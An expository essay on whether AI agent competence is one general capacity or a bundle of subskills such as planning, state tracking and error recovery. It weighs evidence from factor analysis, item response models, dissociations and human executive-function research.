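# Is Agency One Skill or Many, and What Evidence Decides It?

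## The question and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until a task ends. Companies use agents to write software, do research and answer customers, and some agents finish long tasks far more reliably than others. Agency here means competence at finishing multi-step tasks without help. On one view, it is a single capacity that an agent has more or less of. On another, it is a bundle of subskills, such as planning and error recovery, that might vary independently. An intermediate view allows for both a general capacity and specific subskills. The answer affects how well success on one task predicts success on another, what evaluators should test and what developers should train.

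Philosophers also use "agency" to mean moral responsibility, free will or conscious intention. The question here does not concern those senses, because a system could finish every task it receives without having any of them.

### Model, harness and environment

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent systems, found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent" and instead listed typical properties, including long-term planning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes planning in its definition. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic gave a much shorter definition at a workshop, where the software developer Willison (2025) wrote it down: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Her definition suits this question better because it doesn't depend on how well the system works. It counts a system that plans badly as an agent, so evidence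 can settle whether planning is part of the same skill as the rest of agency.

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the caller puts back into its input. The harness is the software around the model that makes up for these limits by supplying tools, memory and instructions and by calling the model in a loop. At each turn, the harness assembles an input from the task, the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the record of earlier turns. The model returns text that may include a tool call, which is a request to run a named piece of code with particular arguments. The harness runs that code against the environment, meaning whatever the agent can inspect or change, such as a customer database or a folder of files. Then it adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop stops when the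 model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps or errors.

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

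Some engineers call the harness a "scaffold", and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that the word "harness" has spread without a single definition. The boundary between model and harness matters because both affect how well an agent performs. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) even argue in *Phronix* that the harness, not the model, determines whether an agent that succeeds at a task once will succeed every time. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers now train leading models with specific harnesses in the loop, so the harness is not a neutral wrapper. A test of "an agent" therefore tests the model and harness together. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against the range of human mental abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare the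 resulting puzzle to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were handed a calculator. A harness that saves a progress file after every step could make a model that is poor at keeping track look good at it, so comparing the subskills of two models requires using the same harness for both.

### A support call, step by step

An invented episode shows where an agent would use the candidate subskills. Its details follow *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test in which an agent works for a telephone company's support desk while a second language model plays the customer. A customer of the simulated company can have several phone lines. Each line has its own setting for roaming, the use of mobile data outside the home network, and the agent's command for enabling roaming needs both a customer number and a line number.

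Suppose a customer travelling in France has no mobile data. The account has two lines, line 1 for the customer's daughter and line 2 for the customer. The agent decides to find the account, work out which line the customer is asking about, check its roaming setting, switch roaming on if necessary, have the customer do the same in the phone's menu, and then ask for a speed test. This is **planning**, deciding which steps to take and in what order. The order matters because an agent that changes a setting before identifying the line might change the wrong one.

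The agent looks up the account and correctly finds that the customer uses line 2 and that roaming is off. It then sends the command to enable roaming, but with the number of line 1. The plan was sound, but the agent failed at **execution**, which is carrying out steps that have already been decided. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish producing an output from deciding which output to produce, and they think the two are at least partly separable.

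The tool reports success, and the agent notes that the customer's roaming is on. This is wrong, because the command changed line 1 and not line 2. The agent has failed at **state tracking**, which is keeping a correct record of how things stand as actions change them. A state-tracking failure could also have caused the wrong command. If the agent had confused the two lines earlier, it would have carried out its intention correctly but from a bad record, and the trajectory would show the same command.

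**Goal persistence** is continuing to direct effort at the assigned goal despite length, distraction or setbacks. Suppose the customer turns roaming on in the phone's menu, still has no data and, while waiting, asks about a cheaper plan. After several turns about prices, a persistent agent returns to the missing connection once the customer has picked a plan. This subskill is harder to classify than the others because it may be a tendency as much as an ability. An agent can know how to test a connection and still not do it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines the related concept of goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal.

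**Error recovery** is noticing a mistake or fault, repairing its effects and still finishing the task. When the agent returns to the fault, it rereads both line records and sees that roaming is on for line 1, the daughter's, and off for line 2, the customer's. It switches roaming off on the daughter's line and on for the customer's, then asks for another speed test, which comes back fast. If the agent had fixed only the customer's line, the customer would have been just as happy, but the daughter's line would have stayed altered. Barres and colleagues grade such tasks by checking conditions on the final state, and a check that covered only the customer's connection would not detect whether the daughter's line had been restored.

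Faults can also come from outside the agent. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that renews a subscription. The payment service takes the money, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent tries again, it charges the customer twice. To repair the fault safely, it must first find out what the first attempt did, which is again state tracking, so the subskills overlap even in their definitions.

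Other researchers divide the work differently. *Skill2Env* (2026), a method for generating training environments, uses five demands: understanding the environment, planning, applying written instructions for tools, staying consistent over long tasks and recovering from errors. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a project for training agents on a wide range of work, uses ten dimensions. Burnell and colleagues classify planning and goal maintenance as executive functions, the abilities that regulate thought and action in pursuit of goals, but classify noticing errors as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no taxonomy of AI capabilities is widely accepted. All these lists are tools for building tests or training data. Naming a component does not show that it varies independently of the others, so planning, execution,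 state tracking, goal persistence and error recovery are also only candidate components.

### Three views of agency

One argument that agency is a single skill starts from the loop. The harness calls the same model, with the same learned parameters, at every turn, and the task each time is to work out what should happen next given everything in the record. Drawing up the plan, filling in the line number, coming back to the data fault and undoing the wrong change are all examples of this task. On this view, the names of the subskills label different moments in a task, and the agent handles them all with one competence. Small differences in that competence would also produce large differences on long tasks, without any separate skill for long tasks. If every step must go right and steps fail independently, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task in about 37% of attempts,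 while one that gets 99.9% right finishes in about 90%.

That arithmetic treats every slip as fatal. Two agents that slip equally often will finish different numbers of tasks if only one of them can repair the damage, which is a first reason to think agency has many parts. Sah and colleagues object to single success rates because such a rate merges the ability to coordinate tools when everything works with the ability to diagnose and repair a fault. Training could plausibly supply the first ability without the second, since examples of smooth, successful runs give a lot of practice in planning and almost none in undoing mistakes. The two abilities can differ even if they share parameters, just as the same model can write fluent French and poor Welsh. There may also be more than five parts. Sah and colleagues ask whether recovery is one quantity or depends on whether a fault strikes before,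 during or after the change the agent was making.

On the intermediate view, performance on a subskill such as state tracking depends on both a general capacity that helps with every subskill and a specific one that helps with that subskill alone. The view fails if the general capacity doesn't help with every subskill, and it also fails if the specific differences don't last. An agent that recovers badly for its overall level should therefore recover badly again on a fresh test. The view is hard to tell from the single-capacity view if the specific parts are tiny, and it becomes close to the many-parts view if the general part is tiny, so much of the disagreement is about how large each part is.

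The views make different predictions about new tasks. Suppose the telephone company wants to move its support agent to insurance claims. If agency is one capacity, the agent's record on long support calls should predict its record on claims, after adjusting for what it knows about insurance. If agency is many skills, the forecast depends on which of them claims work requires. For a claim whose documents change for months, the agent's ability to track state would be more informative than its overall success rate. The intermediate view starts with the overall rate and adjusts it for the agent's particular strengths and weaknesses. Such forecasts matter more in safety assessments. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) holds that demonstrations of autonomous programming cannot establish that an agent is capable of dangerous work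 such as weapons engineering.

If agency is a single capacity, a modest set of long and varied tasks would be enough to evaluate it, and a separate recovery test would mostly measure the same thing again. An evaluator who thinks it has many parts needs a test for each, including tasks with deliberate faults. Burnell and colleagues ask for targeted tests that isolate each mental faculty, though they also insist that such tests cannot replace trials of the whole workflow. On the intermediate view, a targeted test is worth running only where it predicts something that the overall score does not.

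Developers face the same choice with more money at stake. The right choice depends on transfer, which is improvement on untrained tasks that results from training on others. If agency is a single capacity, transfer should be broad, and practice on any sufficiently demanding long tasks should improve all five subskills. If it consists of separate parts, transfer should be narrow, and a developer has to find the weak part and build practice for it, as *Skill2Env* does by designing environments around named demands. On the intermediate view, training should produce broad gains but leave some particular weaknesses in place.

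### Scores and what lies behind them

Much of the evidence on these predictions comes from benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies, because nobody can test a system in every situation it might meet.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. Suppose twenty agents take a planning benchmark and a recovery benchmark. If recovery scores rise in close proportion to planning scores, the correlation is near 1. If planning scores don't help predict recovery scores, it is near 0. If agents that plan well tend to recover badly, it is negative.

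A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from patterns across several test scores. For example, teachers notice that pupils who are good at algebra are usually good at geometry, and put both down to "mathematical ability", which no exam measures directly. The single-capacity view is that one latent variable lies behind the scores on all five subskills, while the many-parts view is that there are several. However, scores for two abilities, such as planning and recovery, can also rise together because a developer improved them separately but in the same release. Researchers therefore also look for dissociations, cases in which one ability is present or improves without the other.

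### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether agency has distinct parts is a separate question from whether agency is distinct from other abilities, such as factual knowledge, mathematical reasoning or coding. Every combination of answers is possible.

| | Agency has no distinct parts | Agency has distinct parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency is not distinct from other abilities** | Finishing a long task is general ability, applied for longer. | Planning goes with mathematical reasoning, state tracking goes with careful reading of long texts, and little holds the bundle together. |
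| **Agency is distinct from other abilities** | Models with equal exam scores differ at finishing long tasks, and the better finisher is better at all five subskills. | Models with equal exam scores differ at finishing long tasks for different reasons: one loses track, another gives up. |

Whether agency is distinct from other abilities and whether it has parts are separate questions, but evidence on one can be mistaken for evidence on the other. If agents' scores on long tasks followed a different pattern from their exam scores, agency would look distinct, but we still wouldn't know how many parts it has. If recovery and planning scores varied independently, agency would look divided, but planning might still be nothing more than ordinary reasoning. *AgentOmnia* mixes the two questions by listing planning and state tracking among its ten dimensions alongside document processing, data analysis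 and coding. A model that does well on coding but badly on planning bears on whether agency is distinct, while a model that plans well but tracks state badly bears on whether agency has parts.

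## What would make a capacity one or many

Someone who calls agency "one skill" may mean any of four things: that scores on the subskills rise and fall together, that one mechanism underlies all of them, that one intervention improves all of them, or that a task needs all of them at once. Each can be true when the other three are false, so evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

Planning and recovery scores can rise together only because a developer improved each skill separately for the same release. The two might then not be one capacity in any of the other three senses. They might depend on different parts of the network, practice in recovery might not improve planning, and many tasks might require only one of them.

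Abilities that share a mechanism can still have scores that don't correlate. The same network may produce all of a model's plans and repairs, but if one company trains its model mostly on planning and another mostly on recovery, planning and recovery scores could be unrelated across companies. Researchers on human intelligence also distinguish correlated scores from a shared mechanism. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, point out that a single factor in people's test scores does not imply a single intelligence module in the brain. Dalliard, a defender of general intelligence quoted in the LessWrong post *g, a statistical myth*, agrees that whether one scale can rank people is a separate question from what the brain is doing.

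An intervention can raise scores on every test even if no single capacity underlies them. Letting an agent take twice as many steps in the harness may raise its scores on tests of all five subskills, just as better lighting helps people both to read and to sew. If the change adds the same number of points to every agent's score, the correlations between tests stay the same.

In the support call with the two phone lines, the agent had to plan, track which line was which and repair its mistake. A failure at any of these could have left a customer with the wrong settings, but needing them all for the same task doesn't make them one ability. In the same way, a car needs both fuel and a charged battery to start, but filling the tank doesn't charge the battery.

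Which sense matters depends on the purpose. For forecasting, it is enough that scores move together, whatever the reason, as long as the pattern holds, but a developer choosing training data needs to know what effect changing the data will have.

### The argument from correlated scores

The usual case for a single capacity starts from correlations. Researchers give many test-takers several tests and apply factor analysis, a technique that describes the scores with a smaller number of latent variables, or factors. If one factor accounts for much of the variation that all the tests share, they call it a general factor. Applied to agency, the argument runs:

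1. If a single capacity lay behind all the subskills, scores on them would correlate positively and one factor would summarise most of the shared variation.
2. Scores on the subskills do correlate positively, and one factor does summarise most of the shared variation.
3. Therefore a single capacity lies behind all the subskills.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Rain makes the street wet, but a burst pipe can too, so a wet street doesn't prove that it rained. To be valid, the argument needs the further premise that only a single capacity would produce such scores.

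The part about one factor also adds less than it seems to. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Shalizi explains that whenever a set of tests all correlate positively, the algebra guarantees a leading factor on which every test has a positive weight. That factor isn't guaranteed to describe much of the variance, but it often does. Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no causes behind them, and found that a single factor described 47% of the variance on average over a thousand repetitions.

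In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman made the original version of the argument, using children's school marks, musical talent and ability to tell two tones apart. At an English preparatory school, the correlations ran from 0.83 between Classics and French down to 0.40 between music and telling tones apart. Spearman attributed them to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", a phrase that allows for several functions more readily than the theory that grew out of it. His evidence was the pattern of the correlations as well as the fact that they were positive. If one factor is responsible for all the shared variation, the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with the factor. For example, tests that correlate with it at 0.9 and 0.8 correlate with each other at 0.72. In a table of such products, the columns are proportional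 to one another, as they roughly were in Spearman's table.

Spearman tried to supply the missing premise. According to *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), Spearman reasoned that abilities common to only some of the tests would produce clusters of high correlations against a background of low ones, so only a general factor could produce the regular table. Thomson noticed that this reasoning assumed the clusters don't overlap.

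### Other ways to get correlated scores

Spearman explained the correlations by a common cause. Van der Maas and colleagues compare this to a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings agree because they all respond to the same temperature. They contrast it with an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without causing it. Their main objection to the common-cause view of human intelligence is that a century of research has produced no agreement on what the cause is. Candidates are easier to name for language models, such as the amount of computation used in training. But more computation could improve many separate abilities, so identifying it as the common cause would establish a shared source of differences between models without showing how many capacities they have. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds two sources of correlation that have no close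 counterpart in tests of people: models learn from overlapping collections of text, and later models tend to be better than earlier ones at everything.

Thomson's alternative is that tests correlate because the abilities they draw on overlap. Suppose the mind contains many small independent abilities, and each test draws on a sample of them. If all the abilities vary equally and a score is the sum of the abilities sampled, the correlation between two tests is the number of abilities they share divided by the square root of the product of the number in each test.

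Suppose there are ten independent abilities and each task uses six of them, chosen at random. A given ability enters both of two tasks with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so two tasks share 10 × 0.36 = 3.6 abilities on average. The formula then gives an average correlation of 3.6 ÷ √(6 × 6) = 0.6. Two sets of six out of ten must share at least two abilities, so no correlation can fall below 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. If a large group took ten such tasks, all the correlations would be positive and one factor would account for about 60% of the variance, the top of the usual range for human intelligence tests. Yet the example contains no general ability, and the chance that a given ability enters all ten tasks is about 0.6%.

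Thomson showed the same thing with dice. For each of 36 imaginary boys, Thomson and some students threw 145 dice and added them up in overlapping groups to make scores on ten tests. No die counted towards more than five of the tests. On Spearman's own criterion, where a value near 1 indicated a general factor, the scores came out at 1.04. Shalizi ran a larger version by computer, with 2,766 independent abilities and eleven tests. Only three of the abilities entered every test, but a single factor described 48% of the variance and passed a standard check that one factor was enough. (That run was on the high side. The average over a thousand fresh draws was 29%.)

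Overlap is a particular concern with agent benchmarks because most of them use whole tasks. A support call, a programming job and a literature search may each require planning, state tracking and recovery from errors. Their scores would then correlate even if those subskills varied independently, so a correlation between two whole-task benchmarks is weak evidence that agency is one skill. A correlation between a narrow test of planning and a narrow test of recovery would be stronger evidence, provided each test measures only the skill it targets.

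Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson implicitly reintroduced general ability, because if every small ability can contribute to any test, the whole collection is just general ability cut into pieces. This is a fair objection if there are thousands of tiny abilities, since nobody could distinguish the collection from a single quantity. It is weaker if there are ten, because two agents with the same total could have quite different strengths, and improving one ability would help with about six tasks in ten and not the rest. Tredoux also objects that when a problem has many interdependent steps, something has to coordinate the abilities, and adding them up doesn't explain how. This objection applies more strongly to agents than to exam questions. Coordination might be the general part of agency or one more subskill.

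Correlations can also arise when separate abilities help each other grow. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) propose that this happens among mental processes during childhood, and they call it mutualism. For example, better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and the strategies make memory more efficient. They compare this to lakes. If lakes with clean water also tend to have more fish and more plants, a factor analysis will find a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist would look for how the water, fish and plants affect each other.

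Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 16 processes whose limits on growth were uncorrelated. Each process stops growing when it reaches its own limit plus 5% of the level of each of the other 15. With a typical limit of 3, a process stops at about 12. Most of its final level therefore comes from the other processes, so an advantage in one spreads to the rest. The final scores correlated at about 0.5, and one factor fitted them well. The result looked almost the same when the researchers removed the effects between processes and gave the processes correlated limits instead, as a common cause would.

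Something similar to childhood development could happen when a language model is trained. A model that keeps good track of its state gets further into practice tasks, so it encounters more faults that it could learn to recover from. The simulation shows only that correlated scores cannot rule this out, not that it happens.

The psychologists Kovacs and Conway revised Thomson's idea in their process overlap theory. They propose that tests draw on executive processes, which direct attention and hold goals in mind, and on processes specific to a domain such as language or space. Nearly all tests sample executive processes, but no single process enters every test item. The executive processes still act as a bottleneck, because strong verbal processes cannot make up for weak executive ones on an item that needs both. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention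 and Intelligence*, simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes each. An item on a verbal test used about 14 verbal and 6 executive processes, while an item on a reasoning test had the proportions reversed. A model with one general factor at the top fitted the scores almost perfectly, although nothing in the simulated people corresponded to that factor. Conway and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and their reanalysis of data from real people didn't reproduce the simulated pattern.

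Process overlap may be the most natural way to picture an agent with partly separate subskills. Keeping track of the assigned goal could be necessary in nearly every task, while knowing how to query a database is necessary only in some. But seeming natural isn't evidence that the picture is correct. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) conclude in *Measuring mental capacity* that Spearman's and Thomson's models are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different things about how the brain works.

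The explanations do differ in what they predict an intervention will do. Strengthening a common cause should improve every test that depends on it. Under Thomson's account, training an ability helps exactly the tasks that use it. Under mutualism, other processes also improve, but by much less: in the 2006 model, raising one process's limit by 1 eventually raises that process by about 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by about 0.19. If process overlap is right, improving the bottleneck should help across domains, while improving anything else should help in only one. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, and said that correlations had left the question entirely open.

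### The argument from a gap in scores

People also infer separate capacities from uneven scores, which is no better than inferring a single capacity from correlations. If an agent gets 90% on a test of planning and 45% on a test of recovery, the recovery test may simply be harder. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, raise this problem for tests of planning itself, where models do much better on some kinds of question than on others. They approach it with item response models, which predict success on each item from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty.

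In the simplest version there is one ability, θ, and each item has one difficulty, b. The probability of success is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of succeeding on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2, a gap due only to the difference in difficulty.

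Now suppose that Agent A scores 90% on planning and 45% on recovery, and Agent B scores 80% and 35%. A single ability for each agent fits these scores to within three points. If A has an ability of 2.1 and B has 1.5, and planning items have a difficulty of 0 and recovery items 2.2, the formula predicts 89% and 48% for A, and 82% and 33% for B.

Agents C and D have the same four scores in another arrangement. C gets 90% on planning and 35% on recovery, while D gets 80% and 45%. If the tests measured a single ability, no choice of abilities and difficulties could produce these scores, because the agent with more of that ability should do better on both tests. C and D must therefore differ in at least two ways.

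That conclusion depends on the crossover being larger than noise. If each test has 100 independent tasks, C's lead on planning is about 2.0 standard errors and D's lead on recovery is about 1.5, which is weak evidence, especially if someone picked this pair from dozens of agents. With 400 tasks per test, the leads are 4.0 and 2.9 standard errors. A real crossover would show that the scores have a second source of differences, but that source might not be a subskill of agency. C's developer may have trained on tasks that resemble the planning test, or D's harness may save a record that makes mistakes easy to find.

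### Can strength in one ability offset weakness in another?

Once a model has two abilities, it needs a rule for combining them. In a compensatory model they add up:

P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d), where d is the item's difficulty.

Let θ₁ be planning and θ₂ recovery. A specialist has θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −1, and an all-rounder has 1 for each. On a task with d = 0, both have a total of 2, so both have an 88% chance of success.

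In a non-compensatory model, the agent has to clear each hurdle separately, and the chances multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

With both difficulties at 0, the all-rounder's chance is 0.73 × 0.73, or 53%. The specialist's is 0.95 × 0.27, or 26%. Raising the specialist's planning from 3 to 5 adds only about one point, because weak recovery caps the chance at 27%. Multiplication represents joint need, and it fits the support call better than addition does, since no amount of good planning would have restored the daughter's line. In process overlap theory, processes add up within a domain and the results multiply across domains.

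Huang and colleagues compared models with one to four abilities under both rules and preferred two abilities that multiply. They found that two abilities that add up did little better than one, and took this as a sign that the abilities cannot substitute for each other. But their additive formula gives both abilities equal weight on every item, so only the sum of the two matters. That makes the formula equivalent to the one-ability model, and it could hardly have done better. A fair comparison would let the weights differ between items. If recovery has a weight of 1.5 on an item and planning 0.5, the specialist's chance falls to 50% while the all-rounder's stays at 88%. If the weights are reversed, the specialist leads by 98% to 88%. Addition with unequal weights can therefore also produce the crossover of C and D. Their result still favours two abilities over one, but they did not properly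 test the additive rule.

Models of this kind use more than the correlations between tests, so they have some chance of distinguishing explanations that correlations cannot. In a later note, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi offers an untried idea, which is to look at the geometry of the scores. If one factor drives three tests, every test-taker's expected scores should lie on a single line in three dimensions, while a large pool of small abilities could put them anywhere.

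### Dissociations

Neuropsychologists have long used the effects of brain damage to argue that certain capacities are separate. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. A double dissociation adds a second case with the opposite pattern. In the textbook example, one patient speaks haltingly but understands most of what others say, while another speaks fluently but understands little. An evaluator could look for similarly selective effects in agents by changing the model, harness or task. For example, shortening the record of earlier turns might impair state tracking but not planning, and some other change might do the reverse.

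A single dissociation can appear even when two tests measure the same ability, if one test is harder than the other. Suppose a change lowers an agent's ability from 3 to 1. On an easy test, with items of difficulty −2, its score falls from 99% to 95%. On a hard test, with items of difficulty 2, its score falls from 73% to 27%. An observer might well report that the change had destroyed one ability and spared another.

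A double dissociation rules out that explanation, as long as more ability never makes a score worse. If one change harms planning but not recovery, and another harms recovery but not planning, a drop in a single quantity can't explain both results. But planning and recovery need not be modules, meaning self-contained parts that each do one job. In Thomson's example, one task uses abilities 1 to 6 and another uses abilities 5 to 10. Damage to ability 1 harms only the first task, and damage to ability 10 harms only the second. The two tasks show a perfect double dissociation even though they share a third of their abilities and neither has its own module.

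This also weakens a standard objection to Thomson. The psychologists Jensen and Eysenck argued that overlapping abilities should make all impairments general, but brain damage sometimes has very specific effects. The objection is strong only if every task uses a large share of the abilities and the damage is widespread.

There are other objections to inferring modules from dissociations. No test measures only one capacity. A planning test may also require the agent to write its plan in an unusual format, and a change that disrupts formatting would look like a loss of planning. If an agent can generate only a limited amount of text, using more of it for planning and less for checking its work would raise the planning score and lower the checking score, whatever the underlying mechanism. And a researcher who searches enough patients or agents for opposite patterns will find some by luck.

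Failing to find a dissociation is also weak evidence. Two separate abilities may always be impaired together because the damage reaches both. Even so, dissociations have revealed structure that correlations missed. Shalizi, following the philosopher Clark Glymour, notes that studies of brain damage uncovered many specific links between mental abilities that no factor analysis had predicted.

### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

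1. Controlled changes with selective effects in both directions. If one change to an agent harms or improves only planning, another affects only recovery, and both results hold on several different tests of each, then the two are at least partly separate. Tracing the effects to different components inside the model would make the case stronger.
2. Broad transfer from training on one subskill. The comparison needs a second model that gets the same amount of unrelated training.
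3. Crossovers that repeat on new tasks and in a different harness.
4. Item response models that predict answers they haven't seen. A model with two abilities should beat a model with one on held-out items by enough to justify the extra numbers it estimates.
5. Positive correlations and a large general factor. These help with forecasting, but a common cause, overlap, mutual help and a general trend towards better models can all produce them.
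6. Gaps between average scores, and counts of which mistakes agents make most often. Either may reflect nothing more than which parts of the tasks are hardest.

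## Human executive function: common ability and separate parts

Psychologists have spent decades asking whether executive functions, the processes by which people control thought and action, are one ability or several. The question arose from work with patients. In 1972 the neuropsychologist Teuber reviewed the effects of frontal lobe damage under the heading of "unity and diversity". Friedman and Robbins (2021), in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, recount that Teuber found a wide variety of problems, but that many patients shared a tendency to react to whatever was in front of them. Later researchers studied the question using healthy volunteers, twins, brain scans and drugs, and their work is an example of how to study the same question in agents.

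### Three functions and nine tasks

Researchers in the 1990s often gave people several well-known executive tests and found that the scores correlated only weakly, usually at 0.40 or less. Many concluded that executive functions are separate abilities. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) suggested that the weak correlations might instead be due to the tests themselves.

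One problem is task impurity. An executive process controls other processes, such as reading or moving, so any test of it measures those too. Suppose people have a minute to name as many animals as they can. Their score depends partly on switching between categories, such as pets and fish, and on remembering which animals they have already named, but it also depends on how many animals they know. Another problem is low reliability, which means that a person's score changes a good deal from one attempt to the next. People change strategy, and a test requires less careful control once they are used to it. Two unreliable scores can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing.

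Miyake and Friedman (2012), in *The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions*, describe how to measure an ability with less interference from reading speed, eyesight or luck on the day. Researchers choose several tasks that look different but require the same ability, then use statistics to extract what the tasks have in common as a latent variable.

Miyake and colleagues applied this method to three functions. Shifting is switching between tasks or rules, updating is replacing information in memory as it goes out of date, and inhibition is holding back an automatic response. They chose these over planning because simpler functions were easier to define exactly. Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015), in *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, illustrate the three functions with someone reading a paper. The reader may have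 to turn to an urgent email and back (shifting), resist checking emails that aren't urgent (inhibition), and hold a useful fact in mind just long enough to write it down before looking for the next one (updating).

The participants, 137 undergraduates at the University of Colorado at Boulder, did three tasks for each function over two sessions of about an hour and a half each. A reliability of 1 in the table would mean a score with no random error.

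| Function | Task | What the person does | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | Plus–minus | Adds 3 to each number on one list, subtracts 3 on another and alternates on a third. The score is the extra time that alternating takes. | not available |
| Shifting | Number–letter | Sees a pair such as 7G and judges either the number or the letter, depending on where the pair appears. | 0.91 |
| Shifting | Local–global | Sees a large shape composed of small ones and reports on one or the other, depending on the colour. | 0.59 |
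| Updating | Keep track | Reads 15 words and recalls the last one from each of several categories. | 0.31 |
| Updating | Tone monitoring | Counts high, medium and low tones separately and responds to the fourth of each. | 0.63 |
| Updating | Letter memory | Recalls the last four letters of a list without knowing when it will end. | 0.42 |
| Inhibition | Antisaccade | Resists looking at a flash on one side in order to see an arrow that appears briefly on the other. | 0.77 |
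| Inhibition | Stop-signal | Sorts words quickly, but does nothing on hearing a tone. | 0.92 |
| Inhibition | Stroop | Names the colour of the letters in a word that spells a different colour. | 0.72 |

Correlations between individual tasks were weak, as in earlier research, ranging from −0.05 to 0.34. Tasks for the same function correlated at 0.24 on average, compared with 0.13 for tasks for different functions. The latent variables correlated much more strongly than the tasks, at 0.63 for updating and inhibition, 0.56 for updating and shifting, and 0.42 for shifting and inhibition.

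A rough calculation shows where the higher numbers come from. Updating tasks correlated with inhibition tasks at an average of only 0.14, but updating tasks correlated with each other at only 0.25, and inhibition tasks at only 0.19. Tasks for different functions could hardly correlate more strongly than tasks for the same function. Dividing 0.14 by √(0.25 × 0.19) corrects for this and gives 0.64, almost exactly what the full model estimated.

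Miyake and colleagues compared theories using confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies the latent variables in advance and measures how far the correlations they imply are from the observed ones. The misfit was 20.3 with three correlated latent variables, 36.2 with a single one and 47.0 with three unrelated ones. A model with more adjustable numbers always fits better, so the improvement has to exceed what chance would produce. Three correlated variables reduced the misfit by 15.9 compared with a single variable and by 26.7 compared with three unrelated ones, and a reduction of 7.8 would have met the usual 5% standard. The functions were therefore related but distinct, which is the human counterpart of the intermediate view of agency.

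The evidence for separating updating from inhibition was much weaker. Treating them as one ability raised the misfit by 4.0, just above the threshold of 3.8 for that comparison, and the 95% confidence interval for their correlation ran from 0.30 to 0.96. The misfit of a model with a single latent variable was also too small to reject that model outright. The participants were students at one university, who are more alike than people in general, and Miyake and colleagues thought the functions might separate less clearly in a more varied group.

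The same students took some more complex tests, including two that clinicians often use. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by a rule such as colour and has to work out from feedback when the rule has changed. Students who were slow at shifting kept using the old rule for longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a person moves disks between three pegs to reach a target arrangement. The number of moves students took depended mainly on inhibition, although psychologists often describe the task as a test of planning. Most people make whichever move brings the disks closer to looking right, without working out the whole sequence, and they struggle when the correct move makes things look worse. Moves that temporarily block the target peg were 33% of the best solution, but 68% of students' first errors came at such moves. Evaluators should be just as suspicious of the labels on agent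 benchmarks, which may not describe the skills being tested.

### A common factor and what is left over

Three correlated latent variables must share something. In later work, Friedman and other colleagues represented the shared part directly with a nested model. Every task depends on a common factor, and tasks for a particular function may also depend on a specific factor that is uncorrelated with the common one:

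letter memory score = a × common factor + b × updating-specific factor + everything else.

Updating and shifting tasks each needed a specific factor in addition to the common one, but inhibition tasks did not. The common factor explained all of the correlation among scores on the three inhibition tasks (antisaccade, stop-signal and Stroop).

Miyake and Friedman regard the common factor as the ability to maintain a task's goal and the information that goes with it, according to *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed*, which rejects this interpretation. The Stroop task shows how this ability could account for inhibition. Reading a word is automatic, but naming the colour of its letters isn't. On a theory of the frontal lobes that Friedman and Robbins describe, the brain holds the current goal as a pattern of activity that strengthens whatever processing serves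 it. If a person keeps the goal "name the colour" active enough, they can name the colour without a separate process to suppress reading. Karhadkar, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions*, similarly describe the common factor as general goal management. They interpret the shifting-specific factor as the ability to replace one goal with another, and the updating-specific factor as working memory and retrieval.

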